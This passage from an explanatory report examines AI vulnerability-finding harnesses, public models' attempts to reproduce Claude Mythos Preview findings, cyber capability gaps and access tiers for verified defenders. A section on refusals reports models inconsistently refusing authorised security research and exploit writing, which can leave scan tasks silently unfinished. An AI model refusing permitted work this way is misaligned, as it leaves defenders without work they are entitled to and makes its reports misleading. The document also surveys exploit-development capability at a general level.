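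With this map, the number of confirmed flaws rose by 96% for Gemma-4-31B, 38% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer-2.5, and did not change for GPT-5.5. The gains weighted by severity were similar, at 86%, 36%, 20% and 2% respectively.

But this comparison changes two things at once. The baseline was a bare prompt that asked for security vulnerabilities in a few sentences. The runs with the map also used DeepSec's full prompt, which explains severity levels, lists about 27 kinds of vulnerability and describes common reasons for false positives. The researchers tested the full prompt without the map too, and those results allow a fairer comparison:

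| Model | Bare prompt | Effect of the full prompt | Full prompt | Effect of adding the map | Full prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | +6.5 | 86.5 | −6.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | +19.0 | 91.5 | −4.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | +41.0 | 71.5 | −29.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | +8.0 | 21.0 | +4.5 | 25.5 |

Adding the map to the full prompt raised the yield only for Gemma, the weakest of the four models, and Gemma's false-report rate also rose, from 20.8% to 32.9%. It found 4.5 more real flaws per run and produced about seven more bad findings. The paper acknowledges that its headline result combines the effects of the map and the prompt, but a reader of the abstract could easily credit the map with gains that came from the prompt.

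The apparent harm to GLM-5.1 also needs caution. The researchers tried six kinds of added information, from code maps to project documents, and GLM-5.1 found between 31.5 and 42 flaws with each. Six such different additions seem unlikely to all undo most of the prompt's benefit. The runs with the full prompt alone came from the first experiment and cost about $71 each, compared with $13 to $24 for the others, so GLM-5.1 may have done more work in them. Composer-2.5 shows a similar gap in cost. For these two models, the table may exaggerate both the benefit of the prompt and the harm from the map.

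Each condition had only two runs, and the map sometimes helped in one and hurt in the other. GLM-5.1 found 29 flaws with the map and 36 with the bare prompt in the first run, but 55 with the map and 25 with the bare prompt in the second. GPT-5.5 found ten fewer flaws with the map in one run and ten more in the other, so its average stayed the same.

A smaller test used 21 files from C and C++ projects, each containing a known vulnerability. The map helped all four models, but only by one or two files each. GPT-5.5 gained as much as Gemma, so the test doesn't support the idea that weaker models benefit most.

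The researchers also gave models an optional tool for querying a code map. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch, yet found fewer flaws (77.5) than when it received the information in advance (91.0). Gemma used it in only three of 32 batches in each run. Cloudflare's agents had likewise ignored their static analyser, so a team should check whether a model used a tool before concluding that the tool is useless.

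### Letting a model improve the harness

A good prompt makes a large difference, and Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested in *MetaVul* whether a model could write a better one. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one patched, and a detector scored on a pair only if it labelled both functions correctly. Under this measure, called pairwise accuracy, a detector that labels every function vulnerable scores zero.

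Every search began with the same short harness, a file that gives the model a method for analysing one function and reads the model's verdict. An optimiser model used the results on 202 pairs to rewrite the harness and tried again, up to 15 times. The researchers then tested the best versions, unchanged, on 430 pairs the optimiser had never seen.

In four searches with different models, pairwise accuracy rose by 11.4 to 23.3 percentage points on the original pairs and by 5.6 to 25.8 points on unseen pairs. The harnesses also improved accuracy by 4.7 to 14.7 points with models not used in the search. The largest of these gains came from using Opus 5 with a harness developed with Opus 4.6, which suggests that an organisation may not have to develop a harness from scratch each time it changes models.

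The new harnesses mostly worked by making the detector more cautious. With GPT-4o, one of them raised the number of correct pairs from 74 to 103 out of 435 and reduced the share of safe functions wrongly flagged from 54% to 33%. But the share of vulnerable functions it caught also fell, from 58% to 43%. A team overwhelmed by false reports might accept missing more vulnerabilities, but a team searching for a rare critical flaw probably shouldn't.

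GPT-4o is an old model, and even the improved harness got most pairs wrong. The detector also saw one function at a time and had no tools, so it couldn't check whether a caller had already made the input safe. *MetaVul* shows that automatic feedback can improve a harness's instructions, but it doesn't test whether the same method could improve the tools, stored state or division of work in a harness like Cloudflare's. The pairs came from public vulnerabilities, so the model may have seen them in training, but every version of the harness would have had the same advantage.

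### When the choice of harness changes the ranking

*SWE-Test* reports much larger harness effects on a task in which the agent can run code. Shi, Lin and colleagues ran fuzzers on 16 real C and C++ programs and recorded inputs that reached deep, previously unexplored parts of the code. In each of 60 tasks, they then gave an agent the source code and asked it to create an input that would make the program take one particular branch. They kept the successful inputs hidden so that a model could not look up a published answer. A computer could check each attempt exactly.

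In one version of the test, the agent could ask how close its latest input had come to the target. This feedback raised the average success rate of seven models in Claude Code from 19.3% to 36.4%. Five of those models also took the test with feedback in Terminus 2, another general harness, and two in the harness that their own developer provides:

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own harness |
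|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | Not tested |

Of these models, GLM-5.2 scored highest in Claude Code and DeepSeek scored highest in Terminus 2. Moving from Terminus 2 to Claude Code added 14 to 32 points, while the best and worst models in Claude Code were only 18 points apart. For this group, the results support the UK government's claim that architecture matters more than the model. A better model still helped, as Qwen3.8-Max reached 55% in Claude Code.

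More tool calls didn't explain the differences in success rates. Kimi-K2.6 typically made 242 tool calls per task in Terminus 2 and 68 in its developer's harness, where it succeeded more often. GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 25% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38.3% at the highest, so a comparison that leaves each model on its default setting may accidentally favour one of them.

Each model tried each task only once, and a few attempts produced no valid score. The tasks also test only part of finding a vulnerability, because the agent has to reach a chosen branch but doesn't have to recognise that anything is wrong there. In a separate test, five models spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs, looking for new paths and bugs. The best model found seven confirmed bugs, and all five together found 13, which is more evidence for combining models.

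A harness built for security doesn't always beat a general one. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 55.8% of the flaws when run in plain Codex but 47.5% when run in OpenAI's Codex Security, which cost about five times as much and often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's result by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost. It also found six flaws that no model had found in a general harness, but each report containing one of them listed more than a dozen findings for someone to read.

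In other cases, the harness mainly affects how many tokens the model uses. Shi and colleagues compared Codex with OpenCode on VEX-Bench, where the agent must determine whether a known vulnerability affects a project. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better in Codex but used more than twice as many tokens. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well in both but used roughly four times as many tokens in Codex. Because the agent is told which vulnerability to investigate, a harness may have less to improve than in an open search.

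## Reproducing the Mythos results with public models

That comparison left out Claude Mythos Preview. From April 2026, other researchers tested more directly what organisations outside Project Glasswing were missing without access to it. They gave public models code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the restricted model. The public models often found the flaws, but in most of the tests the researchers told them where to look.

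### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness. It puts a program and its source code in an isolated container, starts Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and gives it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability in the program. The agent reads the code, runs the program to test its ideas, and either reports that it found nothing or submits a proof of concept.

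Each agent focuses on a different file, so hundreds of agents don't all find the same flaw. As in Mozilla's harness, a model first scores the files, here from 1 to 5, and the agents start with the highest-scoring ones. At the end, another agent checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

Anthropic ran this harness about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. That run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen more findings. If there were 40 in all, the average cost would be less than $500 each. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found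 several flaws, including one that was 16 years old.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

The false-report rate for these findings was 9.4%. Anthropic gives no rate for the 16,817 findings that the model rated less serious. It projects that the 6,202 findings will include nearly 3,900 true high or critical vulnerabilities, which assumes that the unassessed reports are as accurate as the assessed ones. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the final number will be lower.

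Reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often in this scan than in an earlier sample. In April, their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports. By May, they had downgraded 493 of the 1,587 real vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical, almost a third.

### Four different tasks

A claim that a public model can also "find" the OpenBSD flaw could refer to any of four tasks:

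| Task | What the model receives | What it would do for the expenses service |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a flaw | One function or short piece of code | Notice that the export function never checks who owns a claim |
| Search a named file | A file, usually with the rest of the code for reference | Pick out the export function from the others in its file |
| Search a whole repository | All the code | Decide that exports are worth examining |
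| Prove or chain a flaw | A suspected flaw and somewhere to run tests | Export Ana's claim as Ben, then combine the flaw with others to get further |

Three sets of tests cover different parts of this scale. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave isolated code to small, cheap models. Vidoc Security, in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, had two leading public models search named files. The security researcher Niels Provos describes using a harness called IronCurtain to search whole codebases in a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

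| Test | Task | Models | Help given | Successes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD | Recognise | Eight small or cheap models | The faulty function and some context | 8 of 8 | 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code |
| Fort, OpenBSD | Recognise | The same eight | The relevant code | One complete answer, one mostly right | Not measured |
| Vidoc Security, five flaws | Search a named file | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | The name of the file | 15 of 30 runs | Not reported |
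| IronCurtain, OpenBSD | Search known code, then prove | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | The faulty code and manual guidance | Found the flaw and reproduced the crash | Not reported |
| IronCurtain, other projects | Search a whole codebase, then prove | Several, including Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 | A project to search, and some help with proof | New flaws or significant bugs in four projects | Not reported |

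### Small models and isolated code

Fort works at AISLE, which has built its own system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. For the FreeBSD test, Fort told each model that the function handled login data from the network and that the sender controlled the length of that data. Each model had one chance to answer, without tools. The function copies the data into a fixed space without checking that it will fit, which is a classic mistake. Even GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected it.

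The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to recognise. It combines a missing check with a method of comparing numbers that fails when the numbers are very far apart. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely. Qwen3 32B, which had given the right answer on FreeBSD, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was correct in every run.

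Even a much lower rate of false alarms would overwhelm a team searching a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten are vulnerable. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the safe functions will produce about 500 false reports, so only about 2% of its reports will be true. Fort's models might do better than 12 in 18 on ordinary safe code, because the corrected function looked so much like the faulty one. But they would have to do far better before anyone could use their reports unfiltered.

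Fort accepts this and argues that the surrounding system has to catch the errors. The tests also showed that the best model for one task may be poor at another. GPT-OSS-120b did best on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD code, but it and most versions of GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged a short textbook program as vulnerable. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified that program as safe but raised false alarms in all three runs on the corrected FreeBSD function. A team choosing a cheap model should therefore test it on safe code of the kind it will scan.

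### Leading public models and named files

Vidoc Security ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, a publicly available coding agent. Vidoc chose five flaws that Anthropic had described and developers had already fixed, and told the models which file contained each one. The model first divided the file into sections, 42 in the case of the FreeBSD file. Separate agents then searched the sections and could consult other files to check their ideas.

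| Target | Kind of flaw | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Missing size check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan, an encryption library | Trusts a certificate that merely resembles a trusted one | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Missing check and faulty number comparison | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Confuses a real value with a marker for "empty" | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Accepts an unsuitable method for checking a signature | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

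Vidoc counts the FFmpeg and wolfSSL runs as partial results because the models identified suspicious code near the flaws. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model found a missing check in the right place but got its consequences wrong. It reported a problem with data of the wrong length, whereas the real flaw could let an attacker forge a certificate for a fake bank website. A developer who trusted that report might have added a length check and left the serious flaw in place.

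Half of the runs found the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, which is impressive but falls short of the claim in the post's title. Three runs per case are too few to measure reliability.

Both models came out before Anthropic's April announcement, so they probably hadn't learned the answers in training. Vidoc doesn't say whether the agents could search the web, where Anthropic had already explained some of the flaws. It also doesn't say how many false reports the agents made about the rest of each file, and an organisation would have to check those too.

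### Whole codebases

Provos had added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw to the system in November 1998. When Provos pointed an early version of IronCurtain at that code, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw by reading the code. The agent couldn't test the flaw because its isolated environment couldn't start an OpenBSD machine. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 through tests of the faulty function until it reproduced the crash, first in the function alone and then on a complete system.

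That trial involved little searching, since Provos already knew where the flaw was. But it exposed weaknesses in the harness, which Provos fixed before trying other projects. In IronCurtain, a central agent chooses which specialised agent works next. It reads a journal of what the others have tried, but never the source code. Each new agent starts with an empty context window and loads what it needs from saved files. The agents begin by testing a single function and build a larger test only when they need one.

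The later runs are better evidence that public models can search for vulnerabilities. The improved harness found previously unreported vulnerabilities or significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects that had already undergone years of fuzzing and security review. With Opus 4.6, it found a flaw in a media framework, though Provos had to help with the final test because a shortage of memory was hiding the crash. Provos then switched to GLM 5.1, an open-weight (downloadable) model, and the harness found an 18-year-old flaw in another library, which a memory checker confirmed.

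Each investigation with Anthropic's models used roughly 10 million tokens and cost $30 on Sonnet or $150 on Opus. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens over five runs, but its lower prices kept the cost close to Sonnet's. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 couldn't operate the workflow. Provos concludes that the model still limits what orchestration can achieve.

Provos has not named the affected projects, because their developers are still preparing fixes. Provos also doesn't say in the post how many investigations found nothing or produced false reports. The results show that public models can find old, serious flaws without being told where to look, but not how often this happens.

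### What a hint is worth

The obvious objection to AISLE's and Vidoc's tests is that pointing a model at the right code removes most of the search. Anthropic paid for about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, whereas Vidoc spent less than $30 per file because it already knew which files to choose.

Fort acknowledges that AISLE's tests did not involve searching a repository, but replies that a good harness narrows the search. It can divide the code into small pieces, give them all to cheap models and filter the results. Fort also points to AISLE's system, which has been searching real projects since mid-2025. More than 180 of its findings across over 30 projects have received CVEs. They include 15 in OpenSSL and all 12 vulnerabilities fixed in one OpenSSL security release.

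The reply works well for Vidoc's tests. Anthropic's harness also gave each agent one file, so scanning a named file is much like one run of a larger search. A team could repeat Vidoc's procedure on 1,000 files for no more than $30,000, which is similar to what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. But the team would also have to sort through the reports from the 999 files that Vidoc did not scan.

AISLE's own tests relied on stronger hints. Software can easily split a program into functions, but determining which values an attacker controls requires tracing data through the rest of the program. If the harness gets this wrong, the model will miss a real flaw or report one that no attacker could exploit.

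AISLE's CVEs are good evidence that a harness can find new flaws without Mythos Preview. They are weaker evidence for Fort's suggestion that many "adequate" models searching everywhere will beat one brilliant model, because AISLE used a range of models and Fort doesn't separate their contributions. The DeepSec results support it better, because some cheap models outperformed expensive ones without being told where the flaws were.

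### Building an exploit

Anthropic's comparison of its models suggests that Mythos Preview's lead depended heavily on the task. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with about 250 to 275 each for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Only Mythos Preview reached the highest level, at which an attacker would take complete control of what the program does next, and it did so ten times.

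The difference was even larger when the models started from known flaws. Opus 4.6 turned Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The original batch included only 22 vulnerabilities, so many of those successes must have used the same flaws, but they still show far greater reliability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting it.

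None of the public-model tests reproduced Anthropic's exploit results. The small models in AISLE's tests could discuss how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview used, and Fort didn't test the alternatives they suggested. Vidoc did not attempt exploits. Provos gathered enough evidence to support a high severity rating for the 18-year-old flaw, but the model refused to finish an exploit.

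Epoch AI's researchers drew a similar distinction in June. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, they found that Mythos Preview had made a large advance in building exploits. They thought its effect on finding vulnerabilities was unclear, because Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending on looking for them. Epoch AI also cites Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that completed what it called a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The company credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

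### Commercial interests

Anthropic sells its models and, in the May update that reported the scan, promoted Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers. AISLE benefits if customers believe that "the moat is the system, not the model", because it has built such a system. Vidoc's post ends with an invitation to try its product. IronCurtain is open source, but Provos wants people to use and contribute to it.

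These interests affect which tasks each company emphasises. Anthropic stresses exploits, where its restricted model had the clearest lead, while AISLE stresses recognition, where cheap models did well. The results they had less reason to publicise are particularly useful. AISLE published its models' false alarms, and Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

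### The gap in December 2026

Public models have since caught up with Mythos Preview on general measures of cybersecurity skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores from Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests:

| Model | Access | Score in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Public, closed weights | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public, closed weights | 171 |
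| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | Public, closed weights | 162 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | Public, closed weights | 157 |

Some scores rest on only a few tests, so small differences may not mean much. The index also measures what a model can do, and its provider may not allow ordinary customers to use all of those abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using their models with the strongest exploit skills. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's general index in November, but that index covers much more than security.

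Open-weight models are further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October that the best of them, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That estimate appears to count back from October to March and April, when GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only four or five months after those two models.

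The UK AI Security Institute instead uses release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Epoch's method helps judge how far behind an open-weight user is today, while AISI's shows how long developers take to catch up.

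The apparent gap also depends on the task. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* ran a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average, according to test results published by NIST. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached step 17, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

By December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on some live tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and released the weights in November.

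Both models ran in the same agent setup, so this test compares the models better than any of the April tests did. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi cost about $42 per successful run. AISI had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards, so refusals shouldn't explain the result.

Organisations may still need outside computing power to use these models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary workstation, and Provos ran the earlier GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's machines. A bank that wants to keep its code private would have to buy or rent suitable hardware.

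### Results by task

Recognising a flaw in isolated code does not require a restricted model, and a small model is enough for simple mistakes. A team will gain more from a good test for false alarms than from a stronger model, at least until it is dealing with flaws as subtle as OpenBSD's.

**Searching a named file** was harder for the public models of early 2026, which completely missed two of Vidoc's five flaws. Newer models would probably do better, but Vidoc's cases are no longer a fair test because explanations of the flaws have been online for months. A new comparison would need unpublished flaws, like those in the DeepSec study.

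**Searching a whole repository** is also possible with public models. AISLE and IronCurtain made discoveries this way, and Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security. It is still unknown how many of Mythos Preview's findings a public model would have missed. Anthropic's crash test suggests that Opus 4.6 would have missed many, but that model is now old, and Cloudflare gave no numbers when it ran other models in its harness.

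IronCurtain showed that public models with suitable tools can prove a flaw by causing a crash. In April, restricted access mattered most for building exploits and long attack chains, and public models have improved most at those tasks since. GPT-6 Astra completed the Zero Energy range with its safeguards disabled. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox exploits that GLM 5.3 built for Ament and colleagues support their claim. Those experiments started from published fixes, so they don't show that the model could have found the same flaws by itself.

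## Getting access: refusals, verified users and published tools

A security team may choose a model for its skill at building exploits, then find that the provider blocks that use. Suppose a tester at the expenses company asks a model to log in as Ben and retrieve Ana's claim. This is routine work if the company has authorised the test and attempted data theft if it hasn't, but the request itself doesn't show who owns the service or whether the owner has agreed. A proof of concept is just as ambiguous, because it can help a developer confirm a flaw or help an attacker start exploiting it.

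Providers train their models to refuse some of these requests and run separate filters that screen what users ask for. Both measures also stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps separate the effects of the two layers. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced security requests, such as developing exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters off, so the model itself would have refused nearly all of them without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Filters may matter more for less sensitive work, such as analysing malware, which this test did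 not cover.

### Inconsistent refusals

The version of Claude Mythos Preview that Cloudflare and other Project Glasswing members received did not have the extra safeguards of generally available models, so the refusals Cloudflare saw came from the model itself. In one project, the model refused to look for vulnerabilities but later agreed to do the same research on the same code. In another, it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then refused to write a demonstration exploit. Identical requests could also get different answers on different runs.

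Cloudflare concluded that these refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and that any model this capable needs additional safeguards before general release. That seems right, because a refusal that depends partly on chance will sometimes block an authorised tester or let an attacker through.

Refusals can also make a scan look more thorough than it was. Suppose a harness runs 500 narrow tasks, each checking one area of code for one class of attack. If the model refuses 4% of them, 20 of those checks are never done, and a report that lists only findings would make those areas look clean. The harness should record each refusal as an unfinished task and pass it to a person.

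Filters can also interrupt a run. OpenAI warns developers that its automated monitoring may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and may occasionally flag legitimate security work. Users who think a block is a mistake can send OpenAI the exact message and the model name. They can also give the response a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately remove a check on the account.

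### The schemes for verified defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax these safeguards for users they have vetted. Ordinary code review and patching don't require membership of either scheme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development |
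| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying individually | Triage, code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Normally leaves standard safeguards on the newest models |
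| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

The checks for Anthropic's lowest tier are fairly light. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows government photo identification, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants must also protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace their API keys (the credentials programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

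Red Team Access requires much more. An organisation must run background checks, control the devices its testers use and restrict outgoing network connections. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs proof of its testers' skill and evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

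All three tiers include the Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now apply to use a successor to the model that Anthropic gave to only a few dozen organisations in April. However, the safeguards vary by tier. A researcher with Defense Access can ask the model to help confirm a flaw, but not to carry out a penetration test. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data. It warns that its filters may also block permitted work.

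OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider security community. Its approvals are more closely tied to particular models. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables access for particular people or projects and someone then turns it on for the request. OpenAI allows testing only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

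The specialised models aren't better at everything. In OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, partly, OpenAI says, because its reports were shorter and less detailed. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but Sol scored higher on the standard version of a harder one. A team that mainly wants to scan code may therefore have little reason to apply for the higher tier.

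Verified users generally give up some privacy. Anthropic requires them to let it retain data to look for misuse, except for internal work by organisations that already have an exemption. By default, they must also let its staff review requests that the automated system flags. OpenAI also monitors verified users, and approval does not entitle them to have their data deleted immediately.

Neither company states in its guide how long it keeps the records or exactly what they contain. A bank should ask before it applies, because its requests may include private code and details of unfixed flaws. It also needs its own logs, because a provider's record of a conversation may not show what a command did after the harness ran it on the bank's network.

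### The case for restriction and its costs

Anthropic justified restricting Mythos Preview by arguing that releasing such a model without stronger safeguards would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the related argument that defenders have a limited time, a "defender's window", to use advanced AI before powerful attack tools become widely available.

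This window may last only a few months, judging by how quickly open-weight models have been catching up on cyber tasks. Restriction helps only if defenders can find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes within that time. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 bugs rated high or critical, and the maintainers had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count probably missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reporting because they needed more time to design fixes.

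O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts but leaves out independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies use. The November release of GPT-6 Cyber gives this objection some support, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. O'Shei names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among its users.

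The objection is stronger for the upper tiers than for the lower ones. Anthropic invites open-source maintainers to apply for Defense Access and aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is much harder for a small company to get, because it may have neither a testing team nor the required certificates. It can hire an approved testing firm, but the firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is making reviews take longer, which reduces the head start that restriction is supposed to provide.

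Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in model credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, beginning with a few large grants. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Both programmes should help organisations that can't afford the models. Credits are less useful to a volunteer maintainer who already has more reports than they can handle, unless the grants also pay for someone to review and release the fixes.

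### Adapting Anthropic's harness

Organisations can use existing tools instead of writing everything themselves. Anthropic says it offers its Glasswing harness to qualifying customers so they can get good results from public models without extensive setup.

How much work remains depends on the code. Anthropic's best-documented searches covered programs such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg, where a crash can often prove a flaw. For the expenses service, a team would have to reconsider every stage, from recon (mapping the target) to the patch:

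| Stage | A program like FFmpeg | The expenses service |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Map the code that reads outside files | Map the pages, the kinds of user and the rule on who may see a claim |
| Find | Look for memory errors in one file | Compare the permission checks on different pages |
| Verify | Run a test file and watch for a crash | Request Ana's claim from Ben's account in staging |
| Report | Give the location and the crash record | Also say which employees could read which records |
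| Patch | Rebuild the program and rerun the test file | Also check that Ana and her manager can still export the claim |

Verification probably needs the most new work, because the team has to build a staging copy, create accounts with the right permissions and decide what counts as a successful attack.

### Claude Security

Claude Security is Anthropic's ready-made scanning product, in public beta for customers on its Enterprise plan. A user selects a repository, and the product returns findings, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The user can then open Claude Code to make the change, but a person must approve every patch.

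In the product's first three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This figure is more useful than a count of suspected flaws because customers fixed these ones. But Anthropic doesn't say how severe they were, how many findings customers rejected or whether anyone later tested the patches.

Customers of Claude Security fixed flaws much faster than the open-source maintainers who had patched 75 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes this largely to who made the repairs. A company can change its own code straight away, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The difference therefore isn't evidence that Claude Security finds better bugs or writes better patches.

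Since August, scans have run on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct a model themselves. A customer who receives only findings and suggested patches can't tell the model to build an exploit. A list of flaws could still help an attacker if the code belonged to somebody else. Anthropic says the product is for code the customer owns.

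This arrangement gives Enterprise customers the results of a restricted model's scans without direct access to the model. Customers don't control how the model works, so they can't turn the scan into a live test of their network. Interactive patching uses whichever models the organisation already has in Claude Code. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

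### OpenAI's products and Cisco's specification

OpenAI's comparable product is Codex Security, which comes in several forms. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* recommends starting with whichever suits work the team already has:

- A reviewer comments on proposed code changes before developers merge them.
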